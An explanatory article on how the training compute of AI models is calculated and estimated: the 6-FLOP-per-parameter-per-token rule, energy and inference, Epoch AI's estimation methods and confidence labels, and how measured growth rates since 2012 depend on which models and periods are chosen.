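# Compute, data and energy in AI scaling, and the growth of training compute since 2012

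## What training compute, data and energy mean for an AI model

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. To train the model, developers run it on large amounts of text or other data, measure its errors, and adjust the numbers to reduce those errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes. Since 2012, the training compute of the largest models has grown about a billionfold, or roughly fivefold a year.

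Researchers follow compute closely partly because they can measure it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute, and noted that the first two are hard to track while compute is unusually easy to quantify. Calculating compute starts with the size of the model and the amount of data.

### Parameters, tokens and training steps

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has about 175 billion of them. Most parameters are weights. A layer of the model multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products to make the numbers it passes to the next layer.

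Text enters the model as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues collected 16.2 billion words of web text for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). That text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

In each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens, predicting each token from those before it, and the training program then changes every parameter once to reduce the error. Kaplan and colleagues usually trained for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long. That is 131 billion tokens in total, so a model went through the 22.9 billion tokens of text between five and six times. Compute depends on the number of tokens processed, including repeats. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens. The cloud provider Lambda reports in its overview, *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, that each batch held 3.2 million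 tokens, which implies about 94,000 steps.

### The 6-FLOP rule

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Two of the six operations come from the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. For each weight, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum.

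The other four come from the backward pass, which runs from the last layer to the first and works out how each weight contributed to the error. Every layer needs two calculations:

- The gradient for the weights, meaning how much the error would change if a weight changed slightly. For each weight the computer multiplies the incoming number by the error signal at the layer's output, and adds the result to a total for the batch. This costs 2 FLOP.
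- The error signal for the layer before. For each weight the computer multiplies the error signal at the output by the weight and adds the result to a sum. This costs another 2 FLOP.

With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of tokens and C for training compute, the rule is:

C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes this calculation in an appendix. Multiplying 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens by 6 gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Regulators use the same arithmetic. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI include an example model with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the figure 6ND gives.

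Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of data, compute can rise faster than either. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) recommend increasing both in equal proportion to make the best use of a fixed compute budget. Under that rule, a model twice as large is trained on twice the data and takes four times the compute.

The rule is an approximation, and some of the operations it omits are negligible. Updating the parameters with Adam, a common training method, takes up to about 18 FLOP per parameter, but this happens only once per batch. For GPT-3's batches, the rule includes about 19 million FLOP per parameter per step, so the update adds about one part in a million. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, checked the split between the two passes by counting operations in several small networks. The backward pass took between one and three times as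 many operations as the forward pass, and close to twice as many in deep networks with large batches. However, the counting software was unreliable, and Epoch AI had to correct its output.

Attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, is a larger omission from 6ND. The compute it needs per token grows with the length of the passage. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, gives the ratio of this extra compute to the rest as about T/8W, where T is the passage length in tokens and W is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. GPT-3 had passages of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so attention added roughly 2%. For a model about 8,000 wide that trains on passages of 64,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as everything else together, so 6ND would miss half the total.

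For sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, N counts only the active parameters, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks of parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about 30 times too high.

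### Totals and rates

FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its rate. Authors often write "FLOPS" for both, which makes them easy to confuse. For example, Lambda puts GPT-3's training at "3.14E23 FLOPS", meaning the total. If that figure were a rate, it would describe a machine about a million times faster than the one that trained GPT-3.

Total training compute is the hardware's computing rate multiplied by the training time. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, does this calculation for GPT-3, assuming 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips that each sustain 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Together the chips perform 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and reach GPT-3's total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in about 13 days. One chip would need 355 years. Older papers often give totals in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for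 a day. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

Energy is the total electricity used, which utilities bill in kilowatt-hours or megawatt-hours (MWh), and power is the rate of using it, in watts, megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). To calculate the energy of a training run, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, multiply its length in hours by the number of processors, the average power per processor, and a factor for the data centre's cooling and other overhead. They put GPT-3's training at 1,287 MWh, which averages about 4 MW over 13 days. At the measured 325 watts per V100, 10,000 chips draw 3.25 MW, and overhead plus a slightly longer run would account for the difference.

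A developer could have used about the same energy by running a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, but the site would have needed only 0.4 MW. Power limits how large a run a data centre can host at once, and energy determines much of the electricity bill. Companies now describe their computing fleets by power. OpenAI's grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 1.9 GW, a fleet uses as much energy in about 40 minutes as GPT-3's entire training did.

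Two training runs that use the same number of FLOP can use different amounts of energy, depending on the chips and the data centre. Patterson and colleagues compared a training job of 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on two sets of equipment. It used 316 kilowatt-hours on standard graphics chips in an average American data centre, and 40 kilowatt-hours on Google's own chips in a Google data centre.

### Training, R&D and inference compute

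Training compute usually means only the compute used in the final run or runs that produced a released model. It includes pretraining, the long first phase of learning from a large body of data, and post-training, the later phases that shape the model for use. The 6-FLOP rule works best for pretraining because post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. The rule doesn't count the compute used to generate the answers.

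R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses for research and development, including experiments, failed runs, unreleased models and final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The MiniMax figure depends on a rough guess about one family of video models and falls to about 12% without it. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

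Inference is running a trained model to produce output. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 would have to process 900 billion tokens for its users, three times the number in its training, before inference matched the compute of the training run. A popular model can easily pass that point. Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by Nvidia, the chipmaker, that inference made up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload. The share is lower at the leading AI developers, which spend unusually heavily on research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between the two. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

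A company's total compute can grow quickly while its largest training run does not, if the new chips are used for experiments or to serve customers. In 2018, OpenAI measured compute per model because it thought this was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are, and most later work has done the same.

### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithmic charts

Studies state growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time, and the two convert as follows:

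doubling time in months = 12 ÷ log₂(yearly growth factor)

yearly growth factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. That is 2.32 doublings a year, or one every 5.2 months. OpenAI's 2018 analysis found a doubling time of 3.4 months, which is 3.53 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 11.5. Growth can also be expressed in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year.

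| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 0.15 | 6× |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | 3,000× |
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | 200,000× |

The first row shows the pace usually associated with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The other two doubling times differ by less than two months, but after five years the results differ by a factor of more than sixty.

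Growth this fast is unreadable on an ordinary chart. If a quantity grows fivefold a year, its value three years ago is less than 1% of today's value, so the earlier history lies flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, usually ten. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) plotted models from 1952 to 2022 this way, on an axis labelled from 10² to 10²⁴ FLOP, and calculated doubling times from the fitted lines. Such charts also make errors look small. An estimate wrong by a factor of two barely moves a point, but at fivefold annual growth it amounts to about five months of progress.

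### Dependence and feedback

Under the 6-FLOP rule, a model with twice the parameters needs twice the FLOP to train on the same data, and therefore more chip time and electricity. The rule involves no feedback, because using more electricity does not make the next model larger.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' version, doubling the parameters lowers the error by about 5% if data and compute are plentiful. In a reinforcing loop, a rise in a quantity leads to a further rise in it. Parekh's *AI: OpenAI shows Growth Scaling with AI Compute* quotes a company statement that describes a "flywheel" of this kind, in which compute improves OpenAI's models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. In a balancing loop, a rise in a quantity sets off effects that push it back, as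 when training runs become so expensive that developers stop enlarging them.

A company's description of its own flywheel does not establish that the loop exists or how strong it is, since compute and revenue could both rise because investors keep supplying money. The remaining questions are how fast training compute has grown and whether that growth causes further growth.

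## How training compute is estimated

Studies of compute growth start from a list of models with a training-compute figure for each. Developers publish some of these figures, and researchers estimate the others. Epoch AI's database, the largest such list, grew out of the 123 systems that Sevilla and colleagues collected in 2022 and now covers more than 3,700 models. *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes three methods for working out the missing figures. OpenAI's 2018 analysis introduced two of them, counting operations and multiplying the chips' speed by their running time. In the third, researchers infer compute from test scores, as a fallback when developers disclose very little.

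### Counting operations

The most reliable method is the 6-FLOP rule, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by 6. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same total that Meta reports.

For other kinds of network, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer. One of its worked examples is the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still follow. A forward pass takes 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens. Tripling the forward pass to include the backward pass gives a total of 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 6-FLOP rule would give 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is too high because about 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in tables that turn words into numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic.

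Operation counting is unreliable when one of its inputs is a guess. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, disclosed that it trained its GLM-4 models on about ten trillion tokens but did not give their size. Epoch AI used an outside source's speculative figure of 200 billion parameters to estimate 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Wording can also be ambiguous. The developer of Yi-34B wrote that it used about 3 trillion tokens, which could mean the size of the dataset or the number of tokens the model processed. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so a reader who does not notice will underestimate the compute by half.

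### Multiplying chips, time and speed

When the size of the model or dataset is unknown, the hardware can give an estimate:

C ≈ number of chips × running time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the maximum rate in its specifications. Training runs fall short of it because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves, typically 30–50% for large runs. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its ImageGPT model, took roughly 2,500 days of V100 time to train. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP if utilisation was 30%, or 1.35 × 10²² FLOP if it was 50%.

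The number format can affect a compute estimate more than utilisation does. The MedBERT paper reports training a medical language model for a week on one V100, but not the number format or whether training used the chip's specialised matrix units. According to Epoch AI, those missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

For a few models, there is enough information to use both methods. Epoch AI's notes on Llama 2-70B give 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from parameters and tokens and 7.7 × 10²³ from 1.72 million chip-hours, a difference of 9%. For Llama 3-70B, the estimates are further apart: 6.3 × 10²⁴ from the operation count and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from the hardware. The hardware figure assumes 43% utilisation, a guess based on a larger model in the same family. The two estimates would agree if utilisation were about 28%. Epoch AI recorded their geometric mean, 7.9 × 10²⁴.

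For Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, counting the operations in training gives an estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the hardware method gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates are not independent, because the hardware method uses Nvidia's own utilisation figure, and developers normally calculate utilisation by dividing the counted operations per second by the hardware's peak speed.

Sometimes training compute can only be estimated from its cost. Mistral, a French developer, spent less than €20 million on training Mistral Large. Epoch AI assumed the company rented H100 chips at €1.90 an hour and ran them at 30% utilisation, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip type and the price came from a guess posted on social media. If Mistral spent under about €18 million, the same calculation puts the model below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements.

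### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The third method runs this relationship backwards:

1. Collect the scores of models with known training compute on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
3. For a model with unknown compute, find the point on each curve that matches its score, and take the median of the results.

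This method assumes that the unknown model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones. Because efficiency improves over time, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation when they answer. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is newer than the others, because better algorithms would probably have made the estimate too high.

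To test the method, Epoch AI took models whose training compute was known, removed them from the data one at a time, and estimated each one's compute from the remaining data. The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
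| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |

The worst result in the table is for DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model from a Chinese company. Its 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion training tokens give a true compute of 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the model was unusually efficient. Epoch AI measured its accuracy at 42% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Nemotron-4 340B had the same accuracy with about 18 times the compute. A method based only on scores cannot distinguish better design or better data from more compute, so it overestimated the compute used to train DeepSeek-V2.

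Leaving a whole model family out of the fit can also produce a large error. Without any Llama 3 models, the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter version was 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI treated as the true value. That value is uncertain, because the database lists 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using benchmark-based figures to study how compute affects performance is also circular. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such studies, and the database records the method behind each estimate so that users can exclude them.

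### How certain the figures are

Each entry in the database has one of three confidence labels. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these labels have stood for 90% intervals since June 2024. The last column below shows how long training compute would take to grow from the bottom of each interval to the top, assuming fivefold annual growth.

| Label | True value probably within | Equivalent growth |
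|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | 8 months |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 17 months |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 26 months |

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, gives examples of the evidence for each confidence label. An estimate would be "confident" if a technical paper reported that 30,000 H100s ran for 45 days. It would be "likely" if it came from a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast, and "speculative" if it came from a comparison with models of similar ability. A single label covers compute, parameters and dataset size and reflects the least certain of the three, so a model with well-documented compute can still get a low-confidence label.

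The intervals are also rough. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate because the figures for hardware and training time come from second-hand reports. Yet its GPT-4 entry of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, much narrower than a factor of 31 each way.

Direct evidence is scarce for the largest models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries and uses slightly different labels. Nine entries are classed as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, only an argument that the model probably passed the threshold. Epoch AI left another 22 models off the list but could not confidently rule out that they passed it too.

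Even the nine high-precision entries vary in quality. The figures for xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3 come from hardware, training time and statements by the company and its owner, Elon Musk. GLM-4's figure depends on a guess about the model's size, and Llama 4 Behemoth's was preliminary because the model was still in training. At most five of the 33 entries therefore have a published total or a count based on reliable inputs.

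### The case of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its size, data or hardware. The list of 33 models gives its training compute as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a low-precision estimate that appears to be based on benchmark scores.

In its analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI calculated the cost of training GPT-4.5 directly from the size of the cluster and the length of the run, because it had better evidence about these than about FLOP. It assumed that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, with each range running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate of the data centre's size.

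Converting the cluster sizes and run lengths to FLOP also requires assuming a utilisation rate. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the smallest cluster and shortest run give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest and longest give 5.6 × 10²⁶. The geometric mean of the two is 2.6 × 10²⁶, about four times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ in the list. Even the smallest cluster running for the shortest time would have to average only 21% utilisation to match the listed figure.

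Other evidence favours the higher range. In the same list of 33, Epoch AI's note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3, whose figure is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as a round number for the cost of GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. A footnote gives a higher cost, slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. The top of the range is less plausible because it would exceed the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

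The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, since the benchmark method's interval allows for a fourfold error. The benchmark figure required extrapolation, because the largest model in the validation table was trained with only 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware evidence is more direct, though it could overstate the total if part of the cluster was doing other work. A figure between 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP seems more likely than 6.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI had revised neither page by late November 2026.

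The choice of estimate affects a trend line most when there are few points. GPT-4 came out just under two years before GPT-4.5. The figure from the list implies that compute grew about 1.8-fold a year between the two models, while the hardware range implies 2.5-fold to 5.4-fold. The same pair of models could therefore indicate a sharp slowdown or growth at the usual pace.

When a trend is fitted to hundreds of models, one wrong value hardly changes the slope, and errors unrelated to a model's date largely cancel out. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate at all. Errors that change over time can distort it, and this is a risk because developers disclose least about recent models. If estimates for older models come from published details and those for newer ones come from a method that gives values four times too low, the trend line will flatten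 even though growth has not slowed.

### What a compute figure includes

Even with complete records, researchers would have to decide which operations to count.

An H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI counts an operation in either format as one FLOP, though the 8-bit operation is less precise. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can therefore record up to twice the FLOP on the same chips in the same time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold improvement to lower-precision formats in explaining why compute has grown faster than power use. If less precise operations contribute less to training, raw FLOP overstates the growth in useful computation.

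A hardware estimate depends on the number format used in training, but an operation count doesn't. If GPT-4.5 trained entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation, its estimated range would double to between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. Comparisons across years need a common format. Lee (2025) used 16-bit speeds, to match GPT-4's training, when calculating in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month.

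A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward its training compute. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token, and it trained on 10.2 trillion tokens. The correct count is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters would give 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵.

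Developers often build a new model by continuing to train an old one. Epoch AI includes the compute of the original, or base, model in the new model's total. That total covers all the training needed to produce the model, but adding up the totals of related models counts their shared training more than once. For example, DeepSeek-V2.5 is a merger of two models that shared their first 4.2 trillion tokens of training. One was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens in total and the other on 10.2 trillion. These add up to 18.4 trillion, but counting the shared tokens only once gives 14.2 trillion, so Epoch AI recorded 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 2.3 × 10²⁴. To avoid a similar problem when it counts models above a threshold, Epoch AI includes only those with a new training run.

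According to its documentation, the database records compute for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower purpose, in a separate column, but the definition that Our World in Data reproduces adds it to the total. Until late 2024, the difference was small for most language models because post-training took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumes that post-training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model.

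A small model can be trained on text generated by a larger one, or directly on the larger model's predictions, a technique called distillation. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash this way, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI notes that Flash implicitly includes Pro's training compute, but its database entry for Flash gives no figure. Epoch AI has since added a separate field for compute used in distillation or synthetic data generation, which appears in a March 2026 copy of the database on DataHub, a data-sharing site.

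When a model trains on synthetic text, its compute estimate can change by orders of magnitude depending on whether it includes generating the text and training the model that generated it. Suppose Llama 3.1-405B generates a trillion tokens, and a model with 8 billion parameters trains on them once. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the text takes 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 17 times as much, and training the large model took about 800 times as much as training the small one. Including the large model's training in the small model's total would reflect the small model's dependence on it, but if ten small models learned from the same text, their totals would count that training ten times.

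## How fast training compute grew from 2012 to 2024

Analysts who measured the growth of training compute after 2012 got answers ranging from a doubling every 3.4 months to less than one doubling in three years. They mostly agreed about the individual models but differed over which models to include, what period to cover, and whether to fit one trend line or several.

### The main measurements

OpenAI's 2018 analysis, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, covered 15 systems, chosen because they were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. The earliest was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularised deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards. Assuming the cards ran at a third of their peak speed, training took 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while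 counting the operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned the game Go by playing against itself, used the most compute, about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. The line fitted to all 15 systems doubled every 3.4 months. The first version of OpenAI's text gave 3.5 months, according to a copy kept by the research group AI Impacts, although the chart's caption gave 3.43.

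In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early neural network. Across the ten older papers, training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law. OpenAI sought only the right order of magnitude for these estimates, because many old papers omit hardware details. It found little sign in the series of the booms and busts in AI funding. However, much of the money in that period went to expert systems, which are not in the series because they run on hand-written rules and need no training.

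By 2021 the fast trend seemed to have stopped. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A model on OpenAI's line would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute takes almost two years to grow a hundredfold.

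Sevilla and colleagues used a much larger sample in 2022. To enter it, a system had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable in some way, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. For models from 2020 onward, which had had little time to collect citations, the researchers used their own judgement. They fitted three lines:

- From 1952 to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months.
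- From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months for most models, which is growth of 4.3× a year.
- From late 2015, a separate group of very large models doubled every 9.9 months, or 2.3× a year. This group started with an early version of AlphaGo, at a level two to three orders of magnitude above the other models.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) repeated the analysis with 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, and found different growth rates for different groups of models. "Top 10" means models that were among the ten largest by training compute when released.

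| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

Training compute for the largest models at individual companies grew at similar rates: 5.3× a year at OpenAI, 4.9× at Google DeepMind and 7.1× at Meta, all with wide uncertainty intervals. Epoch AI summarised the recent trend as 4–5× a year.

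Its current estimate is that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. The estimate is based on the five largest language models at each date, whose compute has grown about 10,000-fold over the period.

### Which models count

A line fitted to the 428 models in Epoch AI's table of notable models since 2010 shows training compute growing 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×, although the headline above the chart gives 4.4×. Compute varies widely even among models from the same month. Two from November 2022 differ by a factor of 19 million: Mogrifier RLSTM, a small language model, used 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and GPT-3.5 used 2.6 × 10²⁴. The line estimates average growth well, but it accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute and so gives a poor estimate of any particular model's compute.

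The choice of models in the sample also depends partly on training compute, the quantity being measured. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify as notable if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Many recent models qualify on cost alone, but few from the early 2010s could have. The rule therefore tends to add large models to the later years, which makes the trend line steeper.

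Restricting the sample to the frontier avoids most of this problem but requires a definition of the frontier. Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large-scale if its compute, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. Under that rule, adding small models to the database lowers the average, so more models qualify. When Epoch AI applied a version of this rule to its 2024 data, it found growth of 3.7× a year between 2010 and 2024, compared with 5.3× for the top 10 models. Changing the cutoff to any number from the top 5 to the top 20 made little difference, with growth between 5.15× and 5.44× a year.

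The narrowest choice is to count only record-holders, models that used more training compute than any earlier one. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to them because a few extreme projects can dominate the result. A very large model also keeps later models that used less compute from counting as records. There were seven record-holders from 2016 to 2022 when the data included AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, and nine when it didn't. Excluding the two programs also shortened the estimated doubling time from 8.5 months to 7.5 and raised the share of variation that the trend line explained from 66% to 93%.

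### Start dates and fields

Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 5.6 months when they started the modern trend in 2010 and 5.7 months when they started it in 2012. The end date matters much more than the start date. For the period OpenAI studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017, Sevilla and colleagues' sample of 31 models gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months was a fair description of those five years.

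For the period from AlphaZero to February 2022, they found a doubling time of 4.5 months. A single line fitted to both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than for either period alone. This can happen because the second period's line starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a twentieth of what the first reaches at the end of 2017 (about 10²¹ FLOP). That drop makes the single line less steep.

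The AlphaGo programs caused part of the drop by raising the end of the first line. But when the researchers left out all the large-scale models, the second line still began at a fifth of the level where the first ended. The typical model in the sample may have become smaller for other reasons, such as which papers the researchers happened to include.

Growth also varied by field, though less than the estimates below might suggest. Between 2009 and 2022, training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems. The estimate for games was 4.5 months, but it came from only 13 systems, and its 95% interval included a decline in compute.

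When the original Transformer appeared in June 2017, language models used much less compute than the largest game-playing systems. They then caught up, which is why Epoch AI found that compute grew 9.5× a year for notable language models from 2017, but only about 5× a year for the largest ones after mid-2020, when they had reached the frontier of the whole field. Growth rates for narrower series can be even more misleading. For OpenAI's main GPT models, the estimate is 10.9× a year, but it is based on just five models and the interval runs from 4× to 63×.

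### How one outlier changes the slope

Suppose a researcher has one model for each of seven consecutive years, and each model uses four times as much compute as the one before. A line fitted to the logarithms of compute gives growth of 4× a year. If one of the seven models instead used 100 times the compute this pattern predicts, its effect on the fitted line would depend on its date.

| Position of the outlier | Fitted growth per year | Doubling time |
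|---|---|---|
| No outlier, or outlier removed | 4.0× | 6.0 months |
| Last year | 6.6× | 4.4 months |
| Middle year | 4.0× | 6.0 months |
| First year | 2.4× | 9.3 months |

A late outlier makes the line steeper, an early one makes it flatter, and one in the middle raises the whole line without changing its slope. Removing the late outlier lowers the estimate from 6.6× back to 4×, even though the other six models are unchanged.

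AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero came out in 2017, near the end of OpenAI's series, near the start of most later studies of large models, and close to the middle of Epoch AI's data for 2010 to 2024. Their effect on estimated growth depends on the period measured. In Epoch AI's data, the training compute of the top 10 models grew by 5.3× a year over the whole period, with or without them. Including them lowers Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, based on a trend line that bends that year.

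One can reasonably argue for excluding the two programs, because most of their compute was used to simulate games that generated training data, which is unusual among machine-learning systems. Whether to count that compute is the same question as whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic text for a language model.

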